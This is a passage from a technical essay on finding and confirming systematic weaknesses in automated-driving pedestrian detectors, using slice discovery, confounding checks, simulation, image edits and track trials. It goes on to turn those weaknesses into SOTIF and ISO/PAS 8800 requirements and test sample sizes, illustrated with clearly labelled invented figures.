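Such a restriction may miss weaknesses, because an ODD describes where a vehicle may operate, and the people who wrote it may never have considered what confuses a particular neural network. It might include rain and darkness, but not a pedestrian whose outline merges with a lamp post. Gannamaneni and colleagues accept that incomplete ODD concepts limit their method, and that clustering could find more novel weaknesses.

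Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, search for slices without predefined labels. They connect each image to its nearest neighbours in an embedding, then look for a group with both high loss and many connections among its members. On a benchmark of known weaknesses, their precision@10 was 47–61%, compared with 36–53% for Domino. But these connections show only that a group is coherent, and Johnson and colleagues found that coherence is a weak predictor of whether people's hypotheses are correct.

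Searching the ODD's terms first and then clustering the errors that the resulting slices don't explain seems better than searching the ODD alone, because the team would otherwise look only for weaknesses it could describe in terms it had already thought of. If several people independently suggest the same name for a cluster, the team can add it to the list of tags and check it on new data. The name would have to pass the same tests as any other, including a test of whether the named condition causes the errors.

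### Using a slice that nobody can name

People will not be able to identify what the members of some clusters have in common. Suppose the search also flagged a cluster of 150 pedestrians, of whom the hypothetical detector missed 36, or 24%. One engineer thinks they are all near bus stops and another blames reflections, but the detector's miss rate is no higher than usual on new images that fit either description.

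The team can still test whether the weakness is real by freezing the embedding and the cluster's boundary, running new images through the embedding, and measuring the miss rate for pedestrians who fall inside the boundary. If the embedding comes from the detector, the team has to keep a copy of the old network, because retraining would change the images' positions in the embedding.

The team could also use the new images as a regression test, a fixed test repeated after every update. They would suit this better than the original 150, because a retrained network could appear to improve on those through selection bias alone.

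Developers can also use the cluster to find training data, by searching unlabelled recordings for images with similar embeddings. In an experiment with image classifiers, Zhang and colleagues scored images by their similarity to the discovered slices and used the scores to retrain the last part of each model, without naming the slices. On a dataset of birds against misleading backgrounds, accuracy on the worst group was 89.8% with Domino's clusters and 90.4% with GH-ESD's slices. On celebrity portraits, it was 82.7% with Domino and 88.2% with GH-ESD. However, if most of the 150 pedestrians came from one drive, the search might mainly return more images from that drive.

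A third possibility is to train a monitor that recognises when a new image falls into the cluster, so that the car can slow down. The team could measure how many misses the monitor catches and how often it raises a false alarm. But the team couldn't tell a driver or regulator which conditions would make the car slow down, and would have trouble designing a track test for those conditions.

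## Does the named condition cause the errors?

In the invented example, the slice "night and dark clothing" is real and has a clear name, but the clothing may not cause the misses. People in dark clothes could differ from other pedestrians in another way that makes them harder to detect, which statisticians call confounding.

To check for it, the developers label 300 pedestrians in light clothing from the same night drives. The network misses 30 of them (10%), compared with 51 of the 300 in dark clothing (17%). Chance alone would produce a gap this wide only about 1% of the time. The developers then split both groups by distance from the camera:

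| Distance | Misses, dark clothing | Misses, light clothing |
|---|---|---|
| More than 40 m | 48 of 200 (24%) | 24 of 100 (24%) |
| 40 m or less | 3 of 100 (3%) | 6 of 200 (3%) |
| All | 51 of 300 (17%) | 30 of 300 (10%) |

In these invented figures, dark clothing makes no difference at the same distance. The dark-clothed group does worse overall because two thirds of its members are far away, compared with one third of the light-clothed group.

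The table also lets the developers predict how many pedestrians would be missed if all 300 dark-clothed ones changed into light coats and stayed where they were. Applying the miss rates of light-clothed people at each distance gives 200 × 24% + 100 × 3% = 51 misses, the same as before. Collecting more images of dark coats would therefore address the wrong condition. It might still reduce the misses somewhat, because many of the people in those images would be far away, and the developers could then wrongly conclude that dark coats had caused the misses.

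The link between coats and distance has several possible explanations. Perhaps the drives on wide, unlit roads took place in winter. Distance could also affect the label, since a faint figure 60 metres away at night looks dark whatever the person is wearing, even to a careful annotator.

With 600 pedestrians, the developers can't rule out a small effect of clothing. The 95% confidence interval for the difference at equal distance is about 5.5 percentage points either way. The interval excludes the full 7-point gap but not a 3-point gap.

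### Comparing like with like in recorded data

Splitting the data by a suspected confounder, as in the table, is called stratification. It takes little work, but the groups quickly become too small as factors are added. Five factors with four levels each would divide the 600 pedestrians among 1,024 groups, most of them empty.

Matching avoids this problem by pairing each member of the weak group with the most similar member of another group. Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) tried it on images from CARLA, a driving simulator, in *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*. They trained a network to label every pixel in 7,394 street scenes and scored from 0 to 1 how well it outlined each of 24,424 pedestrians. The simulator builds its pedestrians from numbered 3D figures, and the network did worst on figures 9 and 23.

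They compared each of these with the four figures on which the network did best. They paired pedestrians by distance, visibility, number of pixels, size and horizontal position in the image, and discarded pairs that were too dissimilar.

| Comparison | Gap in average score | Gap after matching |
|---|---|---|
| Figure 4 against figure 9 | 0.163 | 0.009 |
| Figure 8 against figure 9 | 0.156 | 0.051 |
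| Figure 24 against figure 9 | 0.174 | 0.023 |
| Figure 26 against figure 9 | 0.183 | −0.027 |
| Figure 4 against figure 23 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| Figure 8 against figure 23 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| Figure 24 against figure 23 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| Figure 26 against figure 23 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

After matching, the gap for figure 9 mostly disappeared, so pedestrians with that figure had probably stood in harder places. Consistent with this, pedestrians with figure 4 who were matched to someone with figure 9 had an average score of 0.41, while the rest of those with figure 4 averaged 0.60. The gap for figure 23 grew, which makes the figure itself a plausible cause. Gannamaneni and colleagues conclude that more training data for figure 9 would be ineffective, whereas more data for figure 23 could help. They did not retrain the network to test this.

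They also left out every pedestrian the network missed completely. Those cases matter most for a braking function, and a figure that the network often misses completely could look harmless in the remaining data.

Stratification and matching share three further weaknesses:

- **They can't adjust for a factor that nobody recorded.** If the dark-clothed pedestrians had mostly walked in front of dark hedges, and nobody had labelled the hedges, the coat would get the blame.
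- **Inaccurate labels leave some of the confounding in place.** Suppose the distance labels in the invented example put 20% of the people in the wrong band. Among those labelled far, the miss rates would be about 22% for dark clothing and 17% for light. Among those labelled near, they would be 10% and 5%. Clothing would seem to matter at every distance, although it doesn't. Automatic tags make this more likely, and Gannamaneni and colleagues report in their later work that CLIP's tags get worse in low light and when something partly hides the pedestrian.
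- **Adjusting for a consequence of the suspected cause hides a real effect.** A dark coat may cause misses by reducing the contrast between a person and the background. If the developers compared only people with equal contrast, the effect of the coat would vanish. The matching on pixel count and size could have had the same result if figure 9 was simply small.

To avoid the last mistake, developers have to decide what influences what before they look at the numbers.

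### Drawing the causes as a network

A Bayesian network makes those assumptions explicit. It is a diagram with a node for each factor and an arrow for each influence. Each node has a table giving its probabilities for every combination of values of the factors that influence it. In the invented example, the type of road could influence both clothing and distance, and distance would influence misses. The developers would have to decide whether the diagram also needs an arrow from clothing to misses.

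*Discovery of Perception Performance Limiting Triggering Conditions in Automated Driving* (Adee, Gansch and colleagues, 2021) uses such a network to look for factors the experts overlooked. The experts draw the diagram, and an algorithm fills in the probability tables from a dataset. Hypothesis tests then identify scenes that the network does not account for well. The experts study these scenes, suggest what might have gone wrong, add the new condition to the diagram and run the tests again.

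Adee's doctoral thesis, *Model Based System Analysis Techniques to Determine Propagation Paths of Functional Insufficiencies* (2023), applied the method to a system that detects vehicles with lidar, a laser-based distance sensor. The original network related missed vehicles to occlusion, reflections, weather and being cut off by the edge of the view. The search led Adee to add traffic density as a triggering condition. One scene that stood out contained cars loaded on a trailer and errors in the ground-truth labels. Label errors are useful to find, but they are faults in the test, so no change to the car would fix them.

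Dense traffic could cause misses mainly because vehicles hide one another. If so, training on crowded roads would help mainly by teaching the detector to recognise partly hidden vehicles, and developers could collect images of those on any road. To separate the effect of hiding from other effects of traffic density, they could compare miss rates for equally hidden vehicles in dense and light traffic.

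The diagram still depends on the experts' judgement. Very different diagrams can fit the same recorded data equally well, and a good fit does not establish the direction of an arrow. Adee lists causality among the framework's limitations. The framework is a disciplined way to generate candidate causes and test them against data, but an experiment that changes one factor gives stronger evidence about its effect.

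### Changing one factor in simulation

In a simulator, developers can render the same scene twice with only the coat changed, so they don't need to find a similar pedestrian for comparison. *Attention Is Not Relevance* (2026) removed objects from CARLA scenes one at a time, kept everything else unchanged and measured how the simulated car's driving changed. This tests whether an object's presence affects the driving. For the invented slice, the developers would keep the pedestrian and vary the coat, then the distance, then both.

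The conclusion carries over to the road only if the network responds to the simulated change as it would to the real one. A simulated coat may reflect headlights unrealistically, and the images may lack the noise that a real camera produces in the dark. Developers can partly check this by first testing whether the simulator reproduces errors they have already seen on the road. If the invented detector missed 24% of distant pedestrians on the road but almost none in the simulator, the simulator would not be reproducing the weakness, and finding no effect of coats there would be weak evidence that they have none on the road.

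Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila matched existing pedestrians because they considered new what-if scenes too resource-intensive to create for many data points, even with a simulator.

### Generated and edited images

Image generators produce more realistic pictures than many simulators but give less control over what is in them. In *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups*, Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues (2023) used one to test how classifiers handle unusual pictures of minivans. They varied the viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background in the text prompt, which gave 18,720 combinations. They tested 1,230 of these, chosen so that every combination of values for any three factors appeared at least once, and generated 16 images for each.

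One of the worst prompts described a small orange minivan, seen from behind, in front of a snowy forest. The classifier VGG16 mistook 25% of these images for snowploughs, while a newer one, ConvNeXt-B, did so for only 1%. Changing a single factor did not cause the error in a third model, a vision transformer, but changing the factors together made it call 300 of 1,000 images snowploughs. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowploughs are more often orange and in snow, and that a rear view hides the plough.

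A test that changes one factor at a time from an easy starting point can miss errors that occur only when several conditions combine. For example, a dark coat might matter only on a wet road at long range, so an experiment on nearby pedestrians in dry weather would not reveal its effect. Developers should therefore also start from cases that failed and check which single change makes the detector succeed.

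Metzen and colleagues also picked 16 real photographs that fitted the prompt. VGG16 mistook 8 of them for snowploughs and ConvNeXt-B mistook 6. The weakness thus seems to exist outside the generated images, but 16 hand-filtered photographs are few, and without ordinary photographs for comparison, the error rate can't be attributed to the combination. ConvNeXt-B's large advantage on generated images almost disappeared on the real photographs, so a developer who chose it because of the 1% would probably have seen more errors than expected.

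Generated images can also fail to show what the prompt asked for. If the prompt asks for a minivan but the generator draws something that looks like a snowplough, the classifier is correct to answer "snowplough", yet the test counts an error. Metzen and colleagues argue that this does not explain their result, because ConvNeXt-B recognised the same images as minivans.

Editing a real photograph keeps more of the scene fixed. *What Do They See?* (2026) removed one object at a time from 210 real driving scenes and filled the gap with plausible background. It used the resulting 3,062 image pairs to measure how much each object affected a driving model's planned path. The protocol in *Mechanistic Interpretability for End-to-End Self-Driving* (2026) allows at most one edit to the front camera image, leaves all other inputs unchanged and reruns the planner.

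An edit supports a causal conclusion only if it changes nothing that matters except the named condition. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Semantic Segmentation Models via Appearance and Geometry Attribute Editing*, found that existing tools often change other things too. For example, changing an object's colour can slightly alter the details around it. They call this "edits leakage" and use a mask of the object's exact outline to restrict the changes. They also discard poor images automatically and use a second segmentation model to exclude damaged regions from the evaluation. This last filter could wrongly exclude undamaged regions that are hard for both models.

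*SparseWAM* (2026), which presents a driving model, relied on people instead. It warns that generative editing "can fail silently", and two annotators inspected every edited image. They checked that the edit was complete, that the road, the other road users and the viewpoint had not changed, and that the result looked real. This is a sensible standard, but the edited images were all taken in daytime. At night, lightening a coat should also change how it reflects the headlights, and an annotator may not notice if the edit gets this wrong.

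Even an edit that looks perfect can leave traces that affect a neural network. A placebo edit, which uses the same tool but leaves the named condition unchanged, helps to measure their effect. Suppose the developers of the invented detector lighten the coats of the 51 dark-clothed pedestrians it missed, and it now finds 6 of them. When they instead replace each dark coat with another dark coat, it finds 5. Almost all of the apparent benefit of the lighter coats then comes from the editing, or from borderline cases that any small disturbance could turn into detections.

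Some editing methods are designed to find failures rather than their causes. *AUTHENTICATION* (2025) keeps a car from a real image and generates new surroundings, using the detector's errors to guide the generation towards images it gets wrong. This can reveal unexpected failures, but the whole background changes at once, so developers would still have to find out which part caused the failure.

### Staged trials on a track

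A track trial uses real light, a real camera and the complete car. Kidd and Spivey (2024), in *A case study of nighttime pedestrian automatic emergency braking performance*, used track trials to test clothing and lighting for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American research body. They drove three 2023 cars at 40 km/h towards an adult-sized mannequin that crossed the road at night. The mannequin wore black, black with a reflective jacket, black with reflective strips, or white. Light towers supplied 0, 10 or 20 lux, and the cars used low beams. Kidd and Spivey also tested the black outfit with high beams and no other light.

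The Honda CR-V hit the mannequin in 84% of trials, the Mazda CX-5 in 88% and the Subaru Forester in 2%. When the mannequin wore black on the unlit road, switching from low to high beams raised the Honda's speed reduction from 0% to 40% and the Mazda's from 30% to 68%. Since the outfit, road and approach speed were the same, the headlights very likely caused the difference.

More visible clothing did not reliably help. Neither the Honda nor the Mazda slowed down for the mannequin with reflective strips, although the Mazda had slowed somewhat for the one in plain black. People see such strips easily, but a team that inferred "brighter clothing prevents misses" from "dark clothing causes misses" would have been wrong about these two cars. The Forester's results suggest that the scene was not impossibly hard. Whether a condition causes failures depends on the system, so causal evidence from one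 detector may not apply to another.

In track trials, the mannequin must look enough like a person to the sensors, and the conditions must not drift between runs. IIHS's *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* describes tests of eight small SUVs in full darkness, each with high beams first and low beams second. A random order would prevent changes over the session from distorting the comparison, as they could with this fixed order.

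The result also concerns the car as a whole, so Kidd and Spivey could not tell whether the hardware was insufficient or the detection algorithms were too brittle. Developers testing their own car can record the network's output for every frame. For the invented detector, they could repeatedly drive toward the same mannequin, dressed sometimes in a dark coat and sometimes in a light one, and compare the distances at which the network first detects it. Such trials cover few situations, so they are best for checking a cause that cheaper tests have already shown to be likely.

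### Does a shared weakness mean the task is hard?

Comparing models provides another kind of evidence. The worst HiBug2 slices overlapped by 86% for the detectors and 31% for the classifiers. Chen and colleagues infer that the detectors failed because the task is inherently difficult, while the classifiers' failures had more to do with the distribution of their data. If that were right, developers could tell from the overlap whether new data would help.

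The inference is weak because the two groups of models differ in more than their task. Three of the detectors were trained on the same dataset, COCO, so a gap in COCO could have given all three the same weakness. Among the classifiers, ResNet18 was trained on ImageNet, while CLIP and BLIP classified the images without explicit training on ImageNet. Classifiers trained so differently might well disagree however hard the task was.

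Two details count in favour of Chen and colleagues. First, the fourth detector, YOLOv8, was trained on street images from the same collection as the test set. If 86% is the average over the six possible pairs of detectors, YOLOv8 must have shared at least 72% of its worst slices with the others on average, even if the other three agreed perfectly. Chance would produce only about 10%. Second, the four pose models had the same design and pretraining data, yet they overlapped less than the detectors did, at 73%, so similar models do not always agree more.

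But a badly drawn box in the shared test set would lower every detector's score. Difficulty and lack of data also often go together, because distant, half-hidden cars are both hard to see and easy to leave out of a training set. In their repair experiment, Chen and colleagues improved one of the detectors with extra images from its weak slices, so more data may still help even when detectors largely share a weakness.

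A better test would be to train one design on two datasets and two designs on the same dataset, then compare the overlaps. The existing result supports a more modest prediction that replacing one of these detectors with another probably won't remove the worst slices.

### How much causal evidence is enough?

Developers need enough evidence to predict which available measures will help, not a full explanation of why the network fails. The evidence they need depends on the measure.

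For the invented detector, the distance table is enough to reject collecting many more images of people in dark coats, but not to choose a replacement, because distance could cause errors in several ways. A far pedestrian takes up fewer pixels and gets less light from the headlamps, and the training set may contain few such people. A sharper camera would provide more pixels, stronger headlamps would provide more light, and new data would fill any gap in the training set. The developers could compare the detector's errors on distant pedestrians by day and by night, then on lit and unlit streets. If the detector finds pedestrians of the same size in the image by day, pixel count alone can't explain the errors.

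A runtime safeguard needs less causal evidence, because a condition can predict misses without causing them. Slowing down whenever the camera detects many dark coats could work in the city where the developers tested it, but it would rely on a link between coats and distance that might not exist in another city or in summer. A rule based on the actual cause is more likely to keep working.

How much evidence developers need also depends on how serious a mistake would be. A stratified table may be enough to justify a week of extra labelling, but developers should want a track trial before committing to new headlamps for a whole model line.

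The developers can also test the prediction directly on a small scale by retraining two copies of the network with extra night-time images. One copy would get images of distant pedestrians in light clothing, and the other would get the same number of images of nearby pedestrians in dark clothing. If distance is the problem and data can fix it, the first copy should miss fewer distant pedestrians in dark clothing, even though none of its new images show dark clothing. If neither copy improves, the developers should check the lighting and the camera before they pay for more data.

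## How does a confirmed weakness become a triggering condition and a requirement?

In the invented example, distance explains the detector's misses at night better than dark clothing does. But the developers found the 40 m boundary in data they had collected to test the effect of clothing, so they check it on 200 new pedestrians who are 40–60 m from the camera at night. The detector misses 48 of them, again 24%.

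This weakness matters for safety only if it can make the car do something dangerous. That depends largely on how far the car travels before it stops:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × deceleration)

Suppose the car starts braking 0.5 s after a detection and then slows at 6 m/s². At 80 km/h, or 22.2 m/s, it travels 11 m before the brakes act and another 41 m while braking, about 52 m in all.

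| Speed | Stopping distance | If the network first detects the pedestrian at 40 m |
|---|---|---|
| 50 km/h | 23 m | The car stops 17 m before the pedestrian |
| 60 km/h | 31.5 m | The car stops 8.5 m before the pedestrian |
| 80 km/h | 52 m | The car hits the pedestrian at about 44 km/h |

At the function's current limit of 50 km/h, misses beyond 40 m leave enough room to stop. If the developers extended the function to main roads with a limit of 80 km/h, the same network with the same miss rate would have a hazardous weakness. Ranking slices by error rate can therefore give a very different order from ranking them by risk.

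The result depends on the assumed braking. A car that can slow at only 4 m/s² on a wet road needs 43 m to stop from 60 km/h, so misses just beyond 40 m matter at that speed too. Hawkins (2025), in *Use case application of PD ISO/PAS 8800 for machine learning (ML) components*, bases the required detection distance on the car's maximum speed and its worst braking performance in bad road conditions.

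How long a miss lasts also matters. At 80 km/h, the car takes about a third of a second to get from 60 m to 52 m away from the pedestrian. A camera that records 10 frames per second captures about three frames in that time. If misses in successive frames were independent, the probability of the network missing the pedestrian in all three would be 0.24³, or 1.4%. If a pedestrian missed in one frame is always missed in the others, the probability is 24%.

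### From missed frames to crashes

Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues (2021), in *The missing link*, developed a method for connecting a detector's misses with a car's crash rate. They multiply three quantities:

crash probability = exposure to a scenario × probability of a dangerous series of misses in it × probability that such a series ends in a crash

Salay and colleagues tried their approach on PointPillars, a lidar-based detector, in a simulated car that approaches a stopped vehicle at up to 40 km/h. The car's tracker follows objects from frame to frame and drops a vehicle only after the detector has missed it nine times in a row. In the worst case, losing the vehicle for another five frames interrupts braking long enough to cause a crash. They therefore treat runs of fewer than 14 missed frames as harmless in this scenario, whereas an ordinary miss rate includes every missed frame.

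They then divided the approaches by whether the scene was crowded, with more than 10 objects within 40 m, since crowding might affect the detector. This condition is similar to those a slice discovery method returns.

| | Ordinary scenes | Crowded scenes |
|---|---|---|
| Test frames | 1,479 | 67 |
| Measured miss rate | 5.2% | 4.5% |
| Upper bound on the miss rate | 6.7% | 11.0% |
| Upper bound on the chance of 14 or more misses per approach | 1 in 87,000 | 1 in 485 |
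| Share of the total risk bound | 11% | 89% |

Crowded scenes are rare and had the lower measured miss rate, but they account for most of the calculated risk because their small sample leaves a wide margin of error. If Salay and colleagues had measured the same 4.5% on 1,479 crowded frames, the bound on a dangerous series would have been about 3 in a million. The 11% may be too low, because the approximation used to calculate it is poor with only three missed frames. An exact calculation gives about 15%.

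The total comes to about one crash in 10,000 approaches. With a stopped car every 500 m, as Salay and colleagues assume, that would be one crash per 5,000 km, far too many for a real car. Their estimate is raised by the assumption that every series of 14 misses ends in a crash, and by a cautiously high frequency of stopped cars. But they also assume that misses are independent, which lowers the estimate, because they acknowledge that a detector that misses an unusual-looking car once will probably keep missing it. The method is therefore more useful for identifying which measurements would most reduce the uncertainty than for predicting a crash rate.

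### What goes into the record

ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to record an AI system's known insufficiencies together with the parts of the input space where they occur, and to report them to the people responsible for the safety of the vehicle. For the invented detector, the entry in the SOTIF analysis could look like this:

| Field | Entry (all figures invented) |
|---|---|
| Scenario condition | At night, a pedestrian is in the car's path 40–60 m ahead, and the car is travelling faster than about 69 km/h, the speed from which it needs 40 m to stop on a dry road |
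| Insufficiency | The network misses 24% of pedestrians at this distance. The specification, written for 50 km/h, sets no limit for it |
| Hazardous behaviour | The car brakes too late or not at all |
| Exposure | One such pedestrian per 100,000 km of night driving on 80 km/h roads |
| Severity | Life-threatening; a detection at 40 m still leads to an impact at 44 km/h |
| Controllability | Low, because the function is driving and the driver may not react in time |
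| Evidence | 48 misses among 200 new pedestrians; no measurable effect of clothing at equal distance; cause within "distance" (pixels, light or training data) still open |
| Owner | The engineer responsible for the detector, with a date for the next review |

The slice's original name, "night and dark clothing", appears only as an explanation that the developers have tested. They should keep it, because otherwise someone may rediscover the slice a year later and order images of dark clothing.

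Conrad and Schildbach (2024), in *Analysis of Functional Insufficiencies and Triggering Conditions to Improve the SOTIF*, compiled such entries for software that plans a car's path six seconds ahead. In one entry, a fast car can't stop within the planning horizon, and an obstacle stands just beyond it. Conrad and Schildbach number triggering conditions and insufficiencies separately, which is practical because one insufficiency can have several triggers. For example, a reversing car or a wrong-way driver may leave the planner without a feasible path.

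They also treat the planner as a component that different cars might use, and write down what they assume about those cars. A supplier of the invented detector would likewise have to state the maximum speed it assumes, because the 24% is harmless in a car limited to 50 km/h but dangerous in one that drives at 80 km/h.

Severity and controllability depend on the function as well. In *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe*, Borg, Henriksson and colleagues (2022) assessed two hazards for SMIRK, an open-source emergency brake for pedestrians that runs in a simulator. They rated missing a pedestrian as very severe but highly controllable, because the human driver can brake. They rated unnecessary emergency braking as less severe but hardly controllable, because the driver cannot counteract it.

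A requirement that limits missed pedestrians needs a second requirement that limits false alarms. Otherwise, developers could meet the first by making the network report a pedestrian on very weak evidence.

### Where the limit comes from

A requirement needs a number, and developers can get it in several ways. The most direct is to start from a risk target for the whole vehicle:

allowed miss rate = allowed collisions per km / (encounters per km × share of misses that end in a collision)

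Suppose the company accepts one collision of this kind per 20 million km of night driving on 80 km/h roads. The car encounters a pedestrian in its path once per 100,000 km, and its radar prevents the collision in 9 out of 10 cases in which the camera misses the person. The camera may then miss at most 5% of these pedestrians. If the radar prevents the collision in only half of the cases, the limit is 1%.

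These figures are invented, but they show that the limit depends on traffic counts and radar tests, which the search for slices does not provide. The calculation is cautious because it treats a miss in one frame as a miss for the whole approach, although the network may find the pedestrian a frame later.

Hawkins derives a requirement for a stop-sign detector in a similar way. He starts with a permitted number of missed signs per 1,000 miles, considers how many signs the car will meet and how many frames it needs to recognise one, and then requires the detector to find stop signs in 95% of frames within 80 m. He doesn't give the permitted number, so readers can't check how he reached 95%.

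For SMIRK, Borg and colleagues adapted most of their limits from earlier research and confirmed by testing that the system could meet them:

| Quantity | Limit | Result on internal test data |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy within 80 m | At least 93% | 96.0% |
| Pedestrians missed within 50 m | At most 7% | 0.28% |
| False detections per image within 80 m | At most 0.1% | 0.42%, or 0.012% after a filter removed unfamiliar images |
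| Five-image sequences with more than one miss, within 80 m | At most 1% | 0.21% |
| Position error within 80 m | At most 50 cm | 12.7 cm at worst |

The distances fit the speeds, since SMIRK checks an object once a collision is less than 4 seconds away, which at its top speed of 70 km/h means within 78 m. But Borg and colleagues don't derive the 7% from a tolerable number of collisions. The network could miss 25 times as many pedestrians and still pass, so the limit would give little warning if a later version became worse. SMIRK's roads are also much easier than real ones, with clear daylight and at most one pedestrian.

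Developers can set a limit based on human performance without crash statistics. The title of *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (2022), a paper on requirements for machine vision, sums up the idea. Most people would find this rule reasonable, and it is strict where people see well. At night it may be too lenient, because a driver using low beams can also overlook somebody 50 m away. Developers would have to measure what people see under the same conditions. For example, Hawkins wants his detector to be at least as capable in fog as a competent human driver, but he shows only that its average precision stays at 0.9 or more up to a certain level of artificial haze. He doesn't show how well a driver would do in the same haze.

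Another possibility is parity, meaning that the detector should do about as well for one group as for others. Borg and colleagues require the detector to identify pedestrians whatever their size or appearance, and they require training data that are fair with respect to gender and age. They report results for eight slices chosen in advance for technical or ethical reasons: near, far, running, walking and partly visible pedestrians, and men, women and children. They set no separate limit for men, women or children. On the internal test data, accuracy was consistent across the slices except for partly visible pedestrians.

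Parity is a good rule for comparing children with adults at the same distance, because nobody should be at greater risk because they are a child. It makes less sense for comparing people at 50 m with people at 20 m, since the nearer ones are easier to see and need to be detected more urgently. Parity also doesn't guarantee safety, because a detector that misses 24% of the people in every group has perfect parity.

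Finally, developers could set the limit at what their model can reach, which is convenient but circular, because a weaker model would get a looser requirement. The model's performance should instead influence the choice of remedy. If the limit derived from the risk target is 5% and no available network gets below 12%, the developers should keep the 5% limit and add another sensor or narrow the ODD.

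The risk target seems the best basis for the limit, with parity as an additional condition for groups of people. The target's inputs are uncertain, but other engineers can examine and correct them.

### How many pedestrians the test needs

The developers of the invented detector adopt the 5% and write:

> At night, the detector shall miss at most 5% of pedestrians 40–60 m from the camera. The developers shall demonstrate this with 95% confidence on independent cases.

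The confidence level means that a detector with a true miss rate of 5% or more should have at most a 5% chance of passing. If the test allows no misses, it needs 59 pedestrians, because 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. It needs 93 if it allows one miss and 208 if it allows five.

All of these tests are equally strict with a bad detector, but the larger ones are fairer to a good one:

| True miss rate | Chance of passing with 0 misses in 59 | Chance of passing with at most 5 misses in 208 |
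|---|---|---|
| 1% | 55% | 98% |
| 2% | 30% | 76% |
| 3% | 17% | 40% |
| 5% | 5% | 5% |

A team that chooses the small test should therefore expect even a good enough detector to fail it quite often. The team must also choose the test size in advance. If it starts with 59 pedestrians, sees one miss and keeps adding pedestrians until the result is acceptable, a bad detector has more chances to pass.

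As in a confirmation set, the cases have to be independent, and consecutive video frames usually aren't. At 80 km/h, the car takes 0.9 seconds to get from 60 m to 40 m from a pedestrian, which gives about nine frames of the same person in the same coat under the same street lamp. A set of 59 frames could therefore come from only seven people. If the network always misses 24% of people and always finds the others, it has about a 15% chance of finding all seven. With 59 different people, the chance of finding them all would be less than one in ten million.

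A common formula estimates how much information the frames contain:

effective number of cases = frames / (1 + (frames per person − 1) × correlation)

The correlation is 0 if misses in one person's frames are independent and 1 if they always occur together. With nine frames per person and a correlation of 0.5, the 59 frames are equivalent to about 12 independent cases. Matching 208 independent cases would take 1,040 frames of about 116 people. Extra frames per person help somewhat, but the team has to estimate the correlation to use them. Picking one frame at random for each of 208 people is simpler.

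How strongly misses are correlated from frame to frame depends on their cause. Salay and colleagues expect errors caused by rain or snow to be independent between frames, but they expect errors caused by a car's reflective surface to persist. Distance changes slowly, so the misses in the invented slice may well persist too.

In a simulator, the number of images can be even more misleading. SMIRK's slice of children contains only one 3D figure, a boy, whom Borg and colleagues reserved for the final verification. Two adult figures produced 135,139 images for the internal tests, so the boy probably appears in tens of thousands. These images can show how distance and walking direction affect the detection of that figure, but they count as only one case when assessing how well SMIRK detects children in general.

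### From a performance requirement to a dataset requirement

The people who collect images can't tell from a limit on misses what to collect. ISO/PAS 8800 requires developers to specify what the dataset must contain and to trace each dataset requirement to the safety requirement it supports. In Hawkins's example, the detector's average precision for stop signs must stay at or above 0.90 across stated ranges of rain, fog, glare, ambient light, obstruction and damage to the sign. He then writes data requirements for relevance, completeness, balance and accuracy.

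*Dataset Safety in Autonomous Driving* (Abbaspour, Patil and colleagues, 2025) gives examples of further dataset properties from ISO/PAS 8800, including independence. A dataset lacks independence if developers split successive frames of one video between the training and test data, or collect both from the same streets.

| Property | Example from the literature | Requirement for the invented detector |
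|---|---|---|
| Relevance | Images are representative of the vehicle's own camera (Hawkins) | Images come from the car's own camera, at night, with low beams |
| Completeness | Samples cover each viable combination of weather, light, obstruction and damage (Hawkins) | Pedestrians stand at all distances from 40 to 60 m, on lit and unlit roads, in light and dark clothing |
| Balance | Each type of road sign has the same number of samples (Hawkins) | The training set has as many pedestrians at 40–60 m as at 20–40 m |
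| Accuracy | Each box contains the whole sign, even if something hides part of it (Hawkins) | Annotators take the distance from lidar, with an error of at most 2 m |
| Independence | Training and test data share no video sequences (Abbaspour and colleagues) | The test set has at least 208 different people and shares no street with the training set |

The accuracy requirement is necessary because wrong distance labels would put pedestrians into the wrong test.

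Balance applies to the training data, and Hawkins notes that developers should not balance verification data in the same way. The 208 distant pedestrians should form a separate test because the overall miss rate depends on the test set's mix of pedestrians.

Hawkins had too few images of heavy rain, so he added artificial rain and had people check a random sample of the results. His images also came from German roads, but the car was to drive in Britain, so the team had to remove signs not used there.

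A dataset requirement can be easy to verify without being useful. Abbaspour and colleagues present "at least 2200 frames" of real-world test data as a proper requirement. Frames are easy to count, but less than four minutes of video at 10 frames per second would be enough. A requirement that counts different people, streets and nights is harder to check but is a much better measure of what the data covers.

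### What the found slices leave out

Requirements written from discovered slices cover only what somebody searched for, so they should supplement the requirements that developers derive from the function itself.

Under ISO/PAS 8800, according to Hawkins, a refined safety requirement must trace either to a safety requirement on the AI system, an assumption or a critical scenario, or to the possible causes of insufficiencies and triggering conditions. SMIRK's requirements came from the first group of sources. Borg and colleagues began with the requirement that the car brake if and only if it is about to hit a pedestrian, and added the requirements on size and appearance when they inspected the draft. Conrad and Schildbach also worked without a list of errors. They found their triggering conditions by studying the planner's design and the operational design domain (ODD), and noticed, for example,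 that the planner would not help form a lane for ambulances in a traffic jam.

Such analysis can also miss things. Wan (2025) found in a master's thesis, *Developing a Tool-Assisted Approach for Triggering Condition Analysis with ISO 21448 Compliance*, that there is no mature method yet for systematically identifying triggering conditions.

Salay and colleagues put every approach that fits none of the named conditions into a remaining group with its own miss rate. This keeps every approach in the calculation, but the group's average can hide a small subgroup with a very high miss rate, so they plan to divide the group further.

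The same thing can happen within a named slice. If 3% of the pedestrians at 40–60 m were children and the detector missed them all, it could still meet the 5% limit by missing no more than 2% of the others. This is a strong reason to set limits for smaller groups, but there is soon too little data to test them. Hawkins's six features have three or four levels each, which makes 1,728 combinations. Running even the smallest test, 59 cases with no misses, on every combination would take about 102,000 independent cases. His dataset has about 52,000 images, spread over 43 types of sign.

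More limits also mean more chances to fail. A detector that misses 2% of pedestrians in each of 20 groups would pass the 208-person test in every group only about 0.4% of the time. The team could lower the required confidence level, but then bad detectors would pass more easily.

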